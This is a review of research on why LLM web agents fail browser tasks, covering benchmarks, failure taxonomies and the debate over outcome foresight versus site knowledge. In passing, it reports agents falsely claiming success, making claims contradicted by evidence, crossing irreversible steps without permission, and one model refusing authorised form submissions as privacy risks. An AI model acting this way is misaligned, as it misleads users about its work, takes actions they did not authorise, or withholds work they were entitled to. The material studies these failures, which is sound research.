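# Why LLM agents fail on web tasks: unforeseen action outcomes and missing knowledge of the site

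## How a web agent works and what counts as failure

A web agent is a large language model connected to a browser. The user states a task in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or cancelling a subscription, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and submitting forms. The best agents now finish most tasks in the standard tests, and researchers disagree about why they fail the rest. Some think agents do not foresee what an action will do. Others think agents do not know the particular site and its controls, or that they misread the page or click in the wrong place.

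People already give web agents access to their accounts. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, a feature of ChatGPT, can browse, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes a rival that fills out forms, books travel and pays at checkout, but asks the user before sending an email or making a purchase.

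### The loop

Most web agents have the same few parts. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a language model that interprets instructions and pages, a memory for intermediate results, and tools that perform the clicks and keystrokes. The harness is the software that connects these parts. At each step, it captures the current page and passes it to the model along with the task and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with one action, which the harness executes in the browser. The harness then captures the page again, whether or not it has changed. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit.

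At each step, the model receives an observation. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the observation consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the active tab. That content can be a screenshot, the page's code, or an accessibility tree, which is a simplified text list of the page's elements with each one's role (link, button, text field), text and a few properties.

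Each way of representing a page to the model has drawbacks. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out that a screenshot omits whatever the browser has not drawn, such as the options inside a collapsed menu. The page code usually contains those options, but it can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that models read. They estimate that a 20-step task on pages of that size would cost about $40 with GPT-4.1. The accessibility tree is far shorter and keeps most of the page's structure, but it leaves out the pictures. Many harnesses therefore send a mix, often the tree plus a screenshot with labelled boxes around the elements.

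An agent can click, hover, type, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address or go back, roughly as a person would with a mouse and keyboard. It can point at an element by its screen coordinates or by a number that the harness has assigned to it. If the observation lists an "Add to Cart" button as element 1582, the model only has to pick that number from the list and output a click on it. With coordinates, the model has to work out where on the screen to click. Matching the intended action to the right element or position is called grounding, and an agent can get it wrong even when its plan is right.

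### The loop as a decision process

Zhou and colleagues write the environment as ⟨S, A, O, T⟩. S is the set of states the site can be in, A the set of actions, O the set of observations, and T the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ in the light of the task and everything it has observed and done so far. The site then moves to a new state,

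sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ),

and the harness extracts the next observation, oₜ₊₁, from it. The whole sequence of observations and actions is the trajectory.

The agent never sees the full state sₜ. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats web navigation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for acting on incomplete information. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.) In WebArena, the transition function T is deterministic, because the researchers host the sites themselves and nobody else is using them. On a live airline site, other customers take seats and prices change between two clicks, so the same action on what looks like the same page can have different results.

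Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest one-way flight from Montreal to Boston on 4 March 2027 and pay with a saved card. It must fill in a date field and, some pages later, press a button that pays for a non-refundable ticket. The hidden state includes the date the site has stored, the seats left, the fare rules and the balance on the card. The observation includes the text in the date field, a price and a button.

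The agent types 04/03/2027. If the site puts the month first, it stores 3 April instead of 4 March. The field shows exactly what the agent typed, so the new observation looks like success, but the state is wrong. An agent that notices April in the search results can still go back and retype the date. Once it has clicked the payment button, going back shows the earlier page but doesn't refund the money. If the page hangs at that moment, the observation barely changes even though the airline has charged the card. An agent that takes the frozen page for a failed click may press again and buy a second ticket. Chae and colleagues use the repeated purchase of a non-refundable ticket as their opening example of agent error.

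The action outcome is the whole difference between sₜ and sₜ₊₁, including changes that never appear on the page, such as the charge to the card. A world model approximates T by predicting what comes next from the current state (in practice, the current observation) and a proposed action. Chae and colleagues build theirs from a language model that writes a short description of what the action will change. Outcome awareness is the ability to make such predictions before acting, which they argue current language models lack. Environment-specific knowledge means facts about one site or control that general knowledge of the web does not supply, such as whether this airline puts the day or the month first.

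These last two ideas overlap more than the debate between them suggests. The date order is a fact about T, and an agent that doesn't know it will also mispredict what typing 04/03/2027 does. A researcher therefore can't tell from a wrong prediction alone whether the agent is bad at prediction or was missing one fact. The payment button separates the two explanations better, because predicting that "Pay now" charges a card doesn't require knowing this particular airline. But whether the fare is refundable may still be specific to this airline, and the site may keep that information behind a collapsed link, where a screenshot doesn't show it.

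### How the benchmarks decide that an agent has failed

Most of the experiments on these questions run on a handful of benchmarks, and the benchmarks do not mean the same thing by failure.

WebArena consists of 812 tasks, generated from 241 templates, on self-hosted copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a software development platform and a content management system. It also includes a map and reference works. For tasks that end in an answer, the evaluator compares the answer with a reference. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, requires certain words, or has a language model judge whether the meaning is the same. For tasks that change something, a program inspects the site afterwards. For example, when the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program checks that the latest post is in the right forum and contains the right words. Some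 tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes by reporting that they can't be done. *VisualWebArena* (2024) applies the same approach to tasks that depend on images.

Mind2Web contains recordings of people doing over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, with the saved pages and the actions they took. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the scoring rules. Element accuracy records whether the agent picked an annotated element, and action F1 measures the overlap between the agent's action and the recorded one. A step succeeds only if the element is right and the action matches fully, and a task succeeds only if every step does. This is strict in a slightly odd way, because an agent that clicks on 4 March in the calendar fails the step if the annotator typed the same date.

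Live versions avoid that by running the agent on the real sites. Mind2Web-Live has about 100 tasks and checks whether the agent reached certain key URLs or page elements. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced the more widely used Online-Mind2Web in *An Illusion of Progress?*. They sampled 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks, found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions, and assembled 300 working tasks on 136 sites. People judge success from the screenshots and the list of actions, as does WebJudge, an automatic judge that uses a language model to extract the task's requirements, select the relevant screenshots and give a verdict. WebJudge agrees with human judges about 85% of the time.

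The flight task could count as failed if the agent's clicks differ from those a person recorded, if the database has no matching booking, or if the screenshots don't convince a judge that the agent succeeded.

### Scores in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, the best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested on WebArena, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The human figure comes from five computer science graduate students who worked through 170 tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work unfinished. They also worked fairly quickly, averaging 110 seconds a task, so 78.24% isn't necessarily the best people can do.

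Agents have nearly closed that gap. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that WebTactix, an agent running on the model DeepSeek V3.2, scored 74.3% on WebArena. WebTactix still led the November 2026 list in *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, maintained by the browser infrastructure company Steel.dev. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a repaired edition, WebArena-Verified, as having audited tasks and reference answers and deterministic evaluators. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports a score of 67.3% on that edition.

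Progress on live sites has been faster still. Xue and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's Operator, the best of six agents, completed 61% of Online-Mind2Web. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported no score above 42.3% in 22 evaluations with two other harnesses. GPT-5.4 has since reached 92.8% using only screenshots.

Despite a score above 90% elsewhere, agents still fail many tasks on the newest benchmark. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks for 20 self-hosted applications. The best two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, both completed 62.3%. On the travel sites, which include a flight search, the best result was 57.7%, or 15 tasks out of 26. The tasks are hard partly because the researchers discarded every candidate that a language model agent solved at the first attempt. About a quarter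 of the tasks also require audio or video. The scores therefore measure performance on tasks chosen to be hard for agents, and are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail on everyday tasks.

These numbers differ partly because of the judge and the harness, not just the tasks. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* lists an agent called Navigator at 78.7% when people judged it and 64.7% when WebJudge did. The top entry, at 97.0%, was scored by a different judge, so its lead over GPT-5.4 may mean nothing. The harness matters more. On Odysseys, a benchmark of long browsing tasks, *CUAWright* (2026) reports 77.5% for GPT-5.4 with its own interface and 33.5% for the same model with a conventional screen-based one. A success rate measures a model and a harness together, so comparing two agents that differ in both shows little about the model or the harness alone.

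Evaluators also make mistakes. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the failed runs of GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena under four settings. In each setting, the reviewers found successful runs that the evaluator had rejected, often because of the answer's format. Correcting these errors raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The reviewers did not recheck the runs that had passed, so the audit could only raise scores.

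Checks may also pass runs that should fail. The forum check described above looks only at the latest post, so it would pass an agent that posted the same question three times. Similarly, a check that tests only whether the right booking exists would pass an agent that bought the ticket twice. The criteria used by Kerboua and colleagues partly cover the process, since they can include required actions as well as end results, but a list of required actions does not by itself catch an extra one.

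A final score also doesn't show how far an agent got. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) scores exploration separately from the end state. On its shopping site, a Claude computer-use agent explored successfully in 98.9% of runs but reached the required end state in 82.8%, so most of its failures there came after it had found its way around.

None of these success rates accounts for how much harm a mistake does. The self-hosted benchmarks involve no real money, and Kerboua and colleagues reset each site before every task, which erases any wrong purchase. Steel.dev also lists ClawBench, which tests agents on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, appointments and job applications, on 144 live platforms. The best score there is 33.3%, although none of the top three entries uses one of the strongest current models. Even on a live site, an agent that never gets past the date field and one that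 mistakenly buys a non-refundable ticket for 3 April both score zero under a plain success rate.

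## The kinds of failure on web tasks

Failures that look the same from outside can have different causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps repeating a failed request. If the agent is ignoring the error message, it needs better monitoring and a limit on retries. If the request is valid but the service has changed or gone offline, changing the agent's reasoning won't help much.

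The classification below sorts failures by what the agent lacked at its first wrong step, and then by whether anyone can undo the damage. It is a synthesis meant for testing the rival explanations against each other, and no published scheme divides failures in quite the same way.

### Which step went wrong first

A failed run usually contains more than one mistake. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted 295 failures, nearly seven per run, in 44 unsuccessful runs of Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents that handles web and file tasks. Agents recover from some failures, so *AgentRx* labels each run only by the first one from which the agent does not recover. *Aegis* (2025) similarly labels the first unsuccessful subtask and ignores slips that the agent corrects without affecting the result.

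The choice of rule can change the diagnosis. Suppose the agent that typed 04/03/2027 and got 3 April instead of 4 March then overlooks "April" in the search results and pays. Under the rule from *AgentRx*, the first wrong step is typing the date, and the cause is that the agent didn't know the site's format. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judge, a language model, to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly. If nothing on the page showed the format, that step is arguably reading the results, where "April" was visible, which would make the same run a failure of perception.

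This section classifies failures the way Barke and colleagues do. We probably classify more of them as knowledge failures than we would under the rule in *TRAJDEBUG*, because ignorance of a site tends to cause errors early in a run.

### What was missing, and whether the damage lasts

The agent can lack any of five things at that step: foresight of the action's outcome, knowledge of the particular site or widget (an interactive control such as a date picker), correct perception and grounding, sound planning and reporting, or a working environment. Planning and reporting include choosing the steps, keeping track of what the user asked for, and writing the final answer. A working environment is a site that loads, is accessible to the agent, and functions correctly.

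*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) treats environmental failures separately. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall has done its part, even though the user gets nothing. The paper therefore uses one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got the result. The classification excludes evaluator errors, such as a judge rejecting a correct answer, because nothing went wrong in the run.

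The second axis, whether the action is reversible, is independent of the cause of the failure. An action is irreversible if its effect lasts and nobody can undo it without great effort or expense, if at all. A failure caused by the same missing fact about dates can therefore fall in either column, depending on whether the agent has already paid.

| What was missing | The user can undo the damage | The damage is permanent or expensive |
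|---|---|---|
| Foresight of the outcome | Presses Back in a half-finished form and loses the entries | Presses "Pay now" again on a frozen page and buys a second ticket |
| Knowledge of the site or control | Types the day first where the site expects the month, and corrects it after seeing the results | Pays for a non-refundable ticket on 3 April because of the same date format |
| Perception and grounding | Opens the message below the intended one | Permanently deletes the file below the intended one |
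| Planning or reporting | Reports the wrong price from the right page | Forgets the user's price limit and buys a non-refundable ticket above it |
| A working environment | Meets a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and cannot continue | Submits an application that the site loses just before the deadline |

### The substitution test

To find out what was missing, a researcher can return the agent to the state just before the first wrong step, supply one thing, and let it continue:

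- For foresight, show the agent the true result of the action it is about to take, including changes beyond the page, such as a charge.
- For knowledge, state the site's rule, for example that dates start with the month.
- For grounding, give the exact element that matches the agent's own description of its target.
- For planning or reporting, restate the requirement or the piece of evidence that the agent dropped.
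- For the environment, repeat the same actions on a working copy of the site.

If the error disappears, the thing supplied is a candidate for what was missing.

Published methods already use substitution, though they replace a whole step. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model consider, for each suspect step, whether a correct alternative was available and whether taking it would have made the run succeed. *CausalFlow* (2026) intervenes on individual steps to find the smallest edit that makes the run succeed, in mathematics, programming, question answering and medical browsing. Both methods help find where a run went wrong, but replacing the whole step can't show why, because a correct step fixes the error whether it came from a lack of foresight or a badly aimed click.

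Language models don't always act the same way twice, so the researcher has to compare many runs with and without the extra information. Any interruption might also make an agent reconsider, so a sensible control would be to supply something true but irrelevant and see whether that helps as well. Because nobody can undo a real purchase, the cases in the irreversible column have to be tested on a simulated site.

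The classes also overlap, and the foresight test causes the most overlap because nearly any mistake with a visible consequence would pass it. Showing the agent the true next page can reveal the date format, because the page shows that the site stored 3 April. It can also reveal a badly aimed click, because the page shows the wrong message open. A workable convention is to prefer the narrowest substitution that prevents the error. If stating one rule is enough, the label is knowledge, even if a preview of the next page would also have prevented the error.

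Someone who thinks foresight is the main problem could fairly object that this convention decides the question in advance. A person who doesn't know a site's date format can still wonder which date 04/03/2027 will produce, and check. The best answer is to report every substitution that works, and to use the narrowest one only where a single label is unavoidable. If previews fix 80% of errors and rules fix 60%, both numbers matter, and the case for foresight is strongest for the errors that only previews fix, which are at least 20% of the total.

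### Four cases

An agent buying a ticket presses the payment button, sees the page hang and presses again. This looks like missing foresight with irreversible damage, though it isn't a clear-cut example. Naming the button wouldn't help, because the agent clicked what it meant to click, but showing it the second charge and second booking that would follow presumably would. However, the agent may know that the button buys a ticket and be wrong only in believing that it hasn't bought one yet. One test is to tell it only that the first payment went through. If that stops it from pressing again, it was mistaken about the present state of the site, which the frozen page hid. Missing foresight still seems the better label, because an agent that thought about outcomes would realise that a payment can succeed while the page hangs, and would check its bookings first.

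Repeated clicking is common, at least in small models. *BrowserForge* (2026) describes 100 runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent. In 29 of them, the agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page stayed the same. Those clicks apparently did nothing, but repeatedly clicking a payment button could be expensive.

The silently reset date comes from Google Flights. *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site reset a date because of its format and that the agent did not notice. Stating the accepted format would have prevented the mistake, so the narrowest label is missing knowledge. The paper counts it as a problem of observation, which is also reasonable because the agent missed the change after it happened. The damage is reversible until someone pays for a ticket.

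A harness can catch this kind of reset without site-specific information. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), the harness reads each field after the agent types in it and reports any difference between the typed text and the field's value. This check would catch the reset on Google Flights but not the 04/03/2027 error, where the field matches what the agent typed.

When an agent clicks the wrong row, the natural substitution is to name the right one, but this also rescues an agent that misunderstood which row the user wanted. The researcher should therefore check which row the agent said it was aiming for. If it said "the 9:40 flight" and clicked the 10:15, the click missed its intended target, and giving the agent the position of the 9:40 row fixes the error. If it said "the 10:15 flight" when the user had asked for 9:40, the failure lies in planning. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026)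 makes roughly this distinction, using one error code for clicks that miss a correctly identified target and another for wrong values or unmet requirements. Whether the error does lasting damage depends on what clicking the row does.

The clearest of the four kinds of failure is a wrong answer from the right page. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the submission deadlines for a 2002 software engineering conference. It retrieved different dates for different tracks, including 25 September 2001 for technical papers and 6 January 2002 for the doctoral symposium. Its final answer gave 21 October 2001 for all eight tracks, which was right for only three. Repeating the agent's notes to it before the final answer might have helped, but a preview, site rule or element name would not have, because the agent had already found the correct dates.

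This failure is common. *WebNavigator* (2026) reports that 58.7% of its agent's failures on WebArena came after the agent had reached the correct page. These include wrong answers, badly formatted answers and missed requirements. *WebXSkill* (2026) also found that the most common failure was a wrong final answer after a correct sequence of steps. Both systems give their agents extra help with navigation or routine procedures, so reporting errors probably make up a larger share of their remaining failures.

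### How published schemes divide failures

Early work classified failures by the action that went wrong. *WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) distinguished operational actions such as clicking and typing, navigational ones such as using a menu, and informational ones such as filtering a table or filling in a form. It ran two agents eight times on each of its small test pages for individual actions and each of its two longer shopping tasks. The text-only agent natbot succeeded in 85% of the operational trials but only 44% of the informational ones. SeeAct, which also used screenshots, succeeded in 76% and 41%.

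Both agents are long out of date, but their failures still show how little a failed action reveals about its cause. Asked to show orders from the USA, natbot searched for "USA" among the names instead of the countries. *WebSuite* can record that filtering failed, but natbot may have picked the wrong control, misunderstood how the table's filter worked or reasoned badly about the request. An agent can also evidently perform an action in isolation and still fail at it within a longer task. SeeAct did well at clicking links on the test pages, yet it failed all 13 times it had to choose a link from search results in the shopping tasks.

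Abuelsaad and colleagues classified failures by whether the agent reported them. Five people ran *Agent-E*, which used GPT-4 Turbo, on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. The agent failed 26.9% of the tasks, reporting failure in 14.1% of all tasks and wrongly reporting success in 12.8%. The split varied widely between sites. On Google Flights, the agent reported failure in 57.1% of tasks and wrongly reported success in 7.1%, while on Booking.com the figures were 4.5% and 68.2%.

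The harm from a failure depends a good deal on whether the agent notices it, though noticing does little to identify the cause. A user who learns that the agent couldn't book a hotel can book one themselves. But an agent that mistakenly believes it has found the right room may pay for the wrong one, and noticing the mistake after paying doesn't help much.

*Fara-1.5* has the most detailed of these schemes. Awadallah and colleagues built it while developing a family of small web agents at Microsoft, extending earlier work by Rosset and colleagues. It has six groups: wrong selections, unsupported claims, errors of execution and strategy, errors at critical points, unrequested side effects, and errors in using the tools, which include missed clicks.

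A critical point is a step at which the agent should stop and consult the user, because the next action is irreversible and the user hasn't authorised it, the request is underspecified, or the agent lacks personal details that a form requires. Agents can err by submitting a form without permission or by refusing to submit it after the user has given permission. The older Fara-7B scored 0% on a set of form-filling tasks in which the user had supplied all the information and authorised submission. It treated nearly every form as a privacy risk. A model trained on this kind of task reached about 80%.

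This class of failure concerns permission, so it only partly overlaps with failures of foresight. An agent can correctly predict a charge but pay without asking, or get permission and then pay for the wrong date.

For an agent using GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, a language model judge found the following errors, with several possible in the same run:

| Error in *Fara-1.5*'s list | GPT-5.4 | Fara1.5-4B |
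|---|---|---|
| Left part of the task undone | 80.3% | 78.9% |
| Click missed the intended element | 31.0% | 45.4% |
| Wrong values or unmet requirements | 17.0% | 36.2% |
| Claim contradicted by the evidence | 15.2% | 41.2% |
| Crossed a critical point without permission | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Awadallah and colleagues do not clearly state what total these percentages are based on. It is probably not all runs, because their solver, which also uses GPT-5.4, completed 83.4% of the benchmark. The largest figure is the least informative about causes, because an agent can leave a task undone for any of the five reasons in the classification above. The small figure for critical points does not estimate how often an agent with a saved card would misuse it. When a Fara model asked the user a question during these tests, the harness automatically replied with an instruction to continue without crossing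 a critical point.

*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) divides failures by stage. The agent can get an incomplete picture of the page (observation), match its intention to the wrong element (grounding), miss a click or be interrupted by a login (execution), or choose the wrong action despite having enough information (decision). The paper draws these stages from earlier studies and doesn't count the failures at each one.

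An experiment compared two versions of the same online shop, with identical products and prices. One version added clearer labels, machine-readable product data and explicit stock information. Across three models and 300 runs, the share of full successes rose from 49.3% to 89.3% with these changes. The redesign made controls easier to identify and facts easier to find at the same time, so we can't tell from this substitution test how many failures arose at each stage.

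None of these schemes has a separate class for outcomes that the agent failed to foresee, and neither do the nine root causes used by Barke and colleagues. The closest categories are the critical points and side effects in *Fara-1.5*. Low counts of foresight failures in this literature are therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the people and models doing the labelling had no category for them. The same is true of failures caused by not knowing a particular site, which tend to be classed under observation, reasoning or unfinished work.

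### Why the percentages do not compare

Three of the sources analysed failures on Online-Mind2Web, and their figures look contradictory:

| Source | Runs analysed | Labels per run | Blocked or broken site | Clicking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenWebRL* | 100 failed runs | One | 51% | 13% |
| Awadallah and colleagues, with GPT-5.4 | Not stated plainly | Several | 4.1% | 31.0% |
| *BrowserForge* | 100 runs, failed or not | One, by order of priority | 9% | 29%, counting only repeated clicks without effect |

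Much of the gap between 51% and 4.1% probably comes from the browsers. The runs behind the *OpenWebRL* figure did not use a browser service designed to avoid bot detection. Awadallah and colleagues used a hosted service that reduces blocking, and then reran the tasks that sites had blocked. The 51% figure alone could mislead an engineer whose agent already has good access to sites into thinking that the agent mostly needs better access.

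Which failures are included in the total matters nearly as much. *OpenWebRL* attributes 40 of its 100 failures to the agent: 27 to reasoning and knowledge, and 13 to grounding. Grounding accounts for about a third of the agent's own failures, close to the 31.0% for GPT-5.4. Counting only these failures removes most of the apparent contradiction between 13% and 31%, though the match may be a coincidence because the agents and labelling rules differ.

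*BrowserForge* reports that only 11 of 100 sampled runs ended cleanly, but an automatic judge scored the same agent as completing 33.3% of the benchmark. Either the sample was unusually bad or the judge passed some runs that never stopped properly. In the second case, some of the runs labelled as click loops may have been successes.

*GTA* (2026) examined 100 failed tasks that required information from several pages. The agent missed a required page in 90% of them and stopped too early in 40%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a run can have several labels. Stopping early is one way to miss a page, so many runs presumably have both labels, and it makes no sense to compare the two as separate explanations for the failures.

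Some failures are due to problems with the benchmark. *WebFovea* (2026) sorted 100 tasks on live sites by the agent's best result across all runs. The agent answered about 55 correctly in at least one run. Sixteen of the sites were unreachable from the researchers' network, and 13 reference answers were out of date or used a different definition. Including or excluding these cases changes every other percentage, since together they could make up more than half of the tasks the agent never answered correctly.

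"Execution failure" means different things in different papers. *WebNavigator* uses the term for an agent that reaches the right page and then answers wrongly. Elnaffar and Rashidi use it for problems such as missed clicks and login interruptions. Under their scheme, a wrong answer drawn from sufficient information would be a decision failure.

The failures researchers find also depend on where they look. Li and colleagues collected 397 failure records from academic papers and 1,196 from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report faults. The records cover many kinds of agents, not just web agents. Those from papers focused on planning, reasoning and perception, while those from GitHub focused on tools, connections and infrastructure. Li and colleagues caution that this difference may reflect what each group notices and reports. A programmer whose product has stopped working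 has more reason to report a broken connection than a researcher studying a model's reasoning.

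## The view that agents do not foresee what their actions will do

Published schemes for classifying agent failures have no label for unforeseen outcomes, so the argument that agents lack foresight depends on experiments that test prediction directly. This argument comes mainly from Chae and colleagues, who presented it in 2024 as a contrast between agents and people.

### The contrast with people

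Chae and colleagues argue that GPT-4 did much worse than people on WebArena because people consider what an action may lead to and avoid the ones that would turn out badly. Someone about to buy a non-refundable ticket can imagine losing the money. Agents, they say, work by trial and error, so they find out what a button does by pressing it. On most pages that wastes only a few seconds, but when the button buys something, the agent learns the outcome too late to avoid it. In the researchers' view, current language models lack the world model that people have, so they propose an agent that simulates outcomes before it acts.

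*World Models for Web Agents*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group, gives an example of a less serious mistake. An agent puts an item in a shopping cart, fails to recognise that the item is there, and clicks the "add" button again. According to the paper, people rarely do this because they keep track of their progress.

This example supports the argument less strongly, because the agent may understand what "add" does and only fail to realize that it has already added the item, as with the second payment on a frozen page. Foresight could still help indirectly, since an agent that expected the cart counter to go from 0 to 1 would know where to look after the first click. But a list of completed steps would work just as well.

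The argument is strongest for a first purchase, where a record of earlier steps doesn't help because it contains no earlier purchase. If the agent doesn't predict that clicking the button will charge the card, it learns this only after the card has been charged.

### Two tests on 100 steps

To check whether language models can foresee what an action will do, Chae and colleagues sampled 100 WebArena tasks and recorded how people carried them out. Each test item consists of the user's instruction, the current page, the action the person took, and the page that followed. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

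In the first test, the model saw the current page and the correct action, and had to choose which of two pages came next. The wrong option was the page from elsewhere in the same trajectory that a text-comparison program rated most similar to the true next page. The models averaged 54.75%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as guessing, and people did significantly better than all four models. Chae and colleagues concluded that these systems lack a world model.

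The second test measured what knowing the outcome is worth. The model had to pick the person's action out of ten candidates, the other nine having come from GPT-4o-mini. With only the current page to go on, the four models averaged 49%, where guessing would give 10%. The researchers then also showed the page that each candidate would lead to. GPT-4o rose from 53% to 73%. (They report gains of "up to 38%", which is a relative figure: 20 points is about 38% of 53.)

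### Whether the tests show that foresight is absent

An average of 54.75% over four models and 100 items means 219 correct answers out of 400. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 60%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because all four models answered the same 100 questions. For any single model, it is about 10 points either way. The results show that these models did badly on the test, but the sample is too small to rank them or to distinguish a weak ability from none.

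The bigger problem is that the wrong option can be very similar to the right one. In an example from Chae and colleagues, the current page sells a fruit tea and the action is a click on "Add to Wish List". Both options are pages titled "My Wish List", and they begin with the same links in nearly the same order. Correctly predicting that the wish list will open doesn't help a model choose, because both pages fit. It has to work out which version of the list contains the tea, in page descriptions that average about 4,000 tokens. A wrong answer could come from poor prediction or from poor comparison of two long, almost identical texts.

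The test also covers only correct actions. None of its 100 items has a model predict the result of a mistake, such as paying a second time, even though the concern about foresight is about mistakes.

Chae and colleagues chose a two-way test because grading free predictions would have needed human or model judges, and they doubted that model judges were reliable. Later in the paper, however, they used a model judge. GPT-4o wrote predictions for the same 100 steps, and the judge, also GPT-4o, found that the predictions covered 33.85% of the sentences about the real next page. That is poor, but a model that could not predict the effects of clicking at all would presumably have scored lower. Some of the missing sentences must also describe things that nobody could foresee, such as which products a search returns.

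The errors of their own trained world model suggest the same. In a sample of 50 wrong predictions, 42% included things that weren't on the real page, such as products the shop doesn't sell. Another 24% were correct but too vague to be useful, and 8% were other errors. The remaining 26% came from misunderstanding how web controls work. In one case, the agent typed a new query into a search box without deleting the old text, and the world model still predicted the right results. Only this last group clearly shows a failure to understand what an action does, while making up products looks more like ignorance of the shop.

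*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) fixes the problem with the wrong option by making it a real page, one that a different action led to from the same starting page. The paper identifies 7,730 starting pages in recorded WebArena sessions from which different runs took different actions. The model under test is given a starting page and one action, and describes what will happen. A second model is given only that description and the two resulting pages, and has to match the description to the right one. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

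GPT-4o scored 49.4%, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model with no special training, scored 62.9%. Qwen3-8B is unlikely to know more about websites than GPT-4o, so a more likely explanation is that GPT-4o's descriptions left out the detail that would have separated the two pages. For example, "The page will update to show the results" may be true but not help the second model choose between them. Otherwise, GPT-4o's low score would be stronger evidence for Chae and colleagues' view than their own test, because the two options here differ in exactly what the action changed.

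The second of the two original tests shows that knowing outcomes helps GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o couldn't predict them. Some of the gain may instead come from knowledge of the site, since the true next page also reveals facts about it. GPT-4o still picked the wrong action 27% of the time when it was given the outcomes, so perfect foresight of the next page would have left a good share of its errors in place. However, some of the actions counted as errors may have been reasonable ones that the human annotator didn't take.

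All four models are also about two years old, and agents have improved a great deal since. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu et al., 2025) had already concluded nearly the opposite, that language models hold enough knowledge of the web to serve as its world model.

### How researchers measure prediction now

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba and Zhejiang University, report the most thorough measurement so far in *WebWorld*. They trained a family of world models on more than a million trajectories, mostly from the open web, and built a benchmark, WebWorld-Bench, to compare them with general models. Each model gets the history of pages and actions and writes out the next page.

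A judge, GPT-4o, then gives two scores. For the factuality score, it compares the prediction with the real next page and rates whether the prediction shows the action's true effect, such as a pop-up opening after a click. For the Web Turing score, it compares the predicted page and the real one without labels and picks the one that looks more realistic. A score near 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

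The benchmark covers nine kinds of prediction, including sessions longer than ten steps, small changes such as a ticked checkbox, work across several tabs, and pages written in different code formats. In the last kind, the model describes the change in ordinary language instead of writing out the page.

| Model | Factuality, average | Web Turing, average | Factuality when describing the change in words |
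|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 35.4% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 36.2% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.3% | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 17.4% | 28.8% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.1% | 42.2% | 37.6% |

A factuality score of 70% is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no world model. Even GPT-4o, which scored at or near chance in both two-way tests, gets 59.5%. A language model assigns these scores and gives partial credit, so they aren't percentages of correct predictions. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge instead, GPT-4o's score fell to 51.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly to 72.8%, so the choice of judge affects the scores more than the ranking.

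The last column is less encouraging, and it may matter more for agents because they think in words before clicking, rather than writing out the next page's code. In words, every model in the table scores below 40%, and Claude Opus 4.1, the best at writing out pages, does about as badly as Qwen3-8B. One possible reason is that most of a page usually stays the same after a click, so a model that writes out the whole page can get much of it right by copying, while a description of the change contains only the part that is hard to predict.

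*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) applied a stricter rule on WebShop, a simulated text-only shop, by requiring the predicted next page to match the real one exactly. Without examples, seven general models scored between 46.1% and 58.8%. GPT-5 scored lowest even though it is a stronger model than several of the others, which suggests that exact matching partly measures whether a model produces the expected wording. With three examples, GPT-5 rose to 65.9%.

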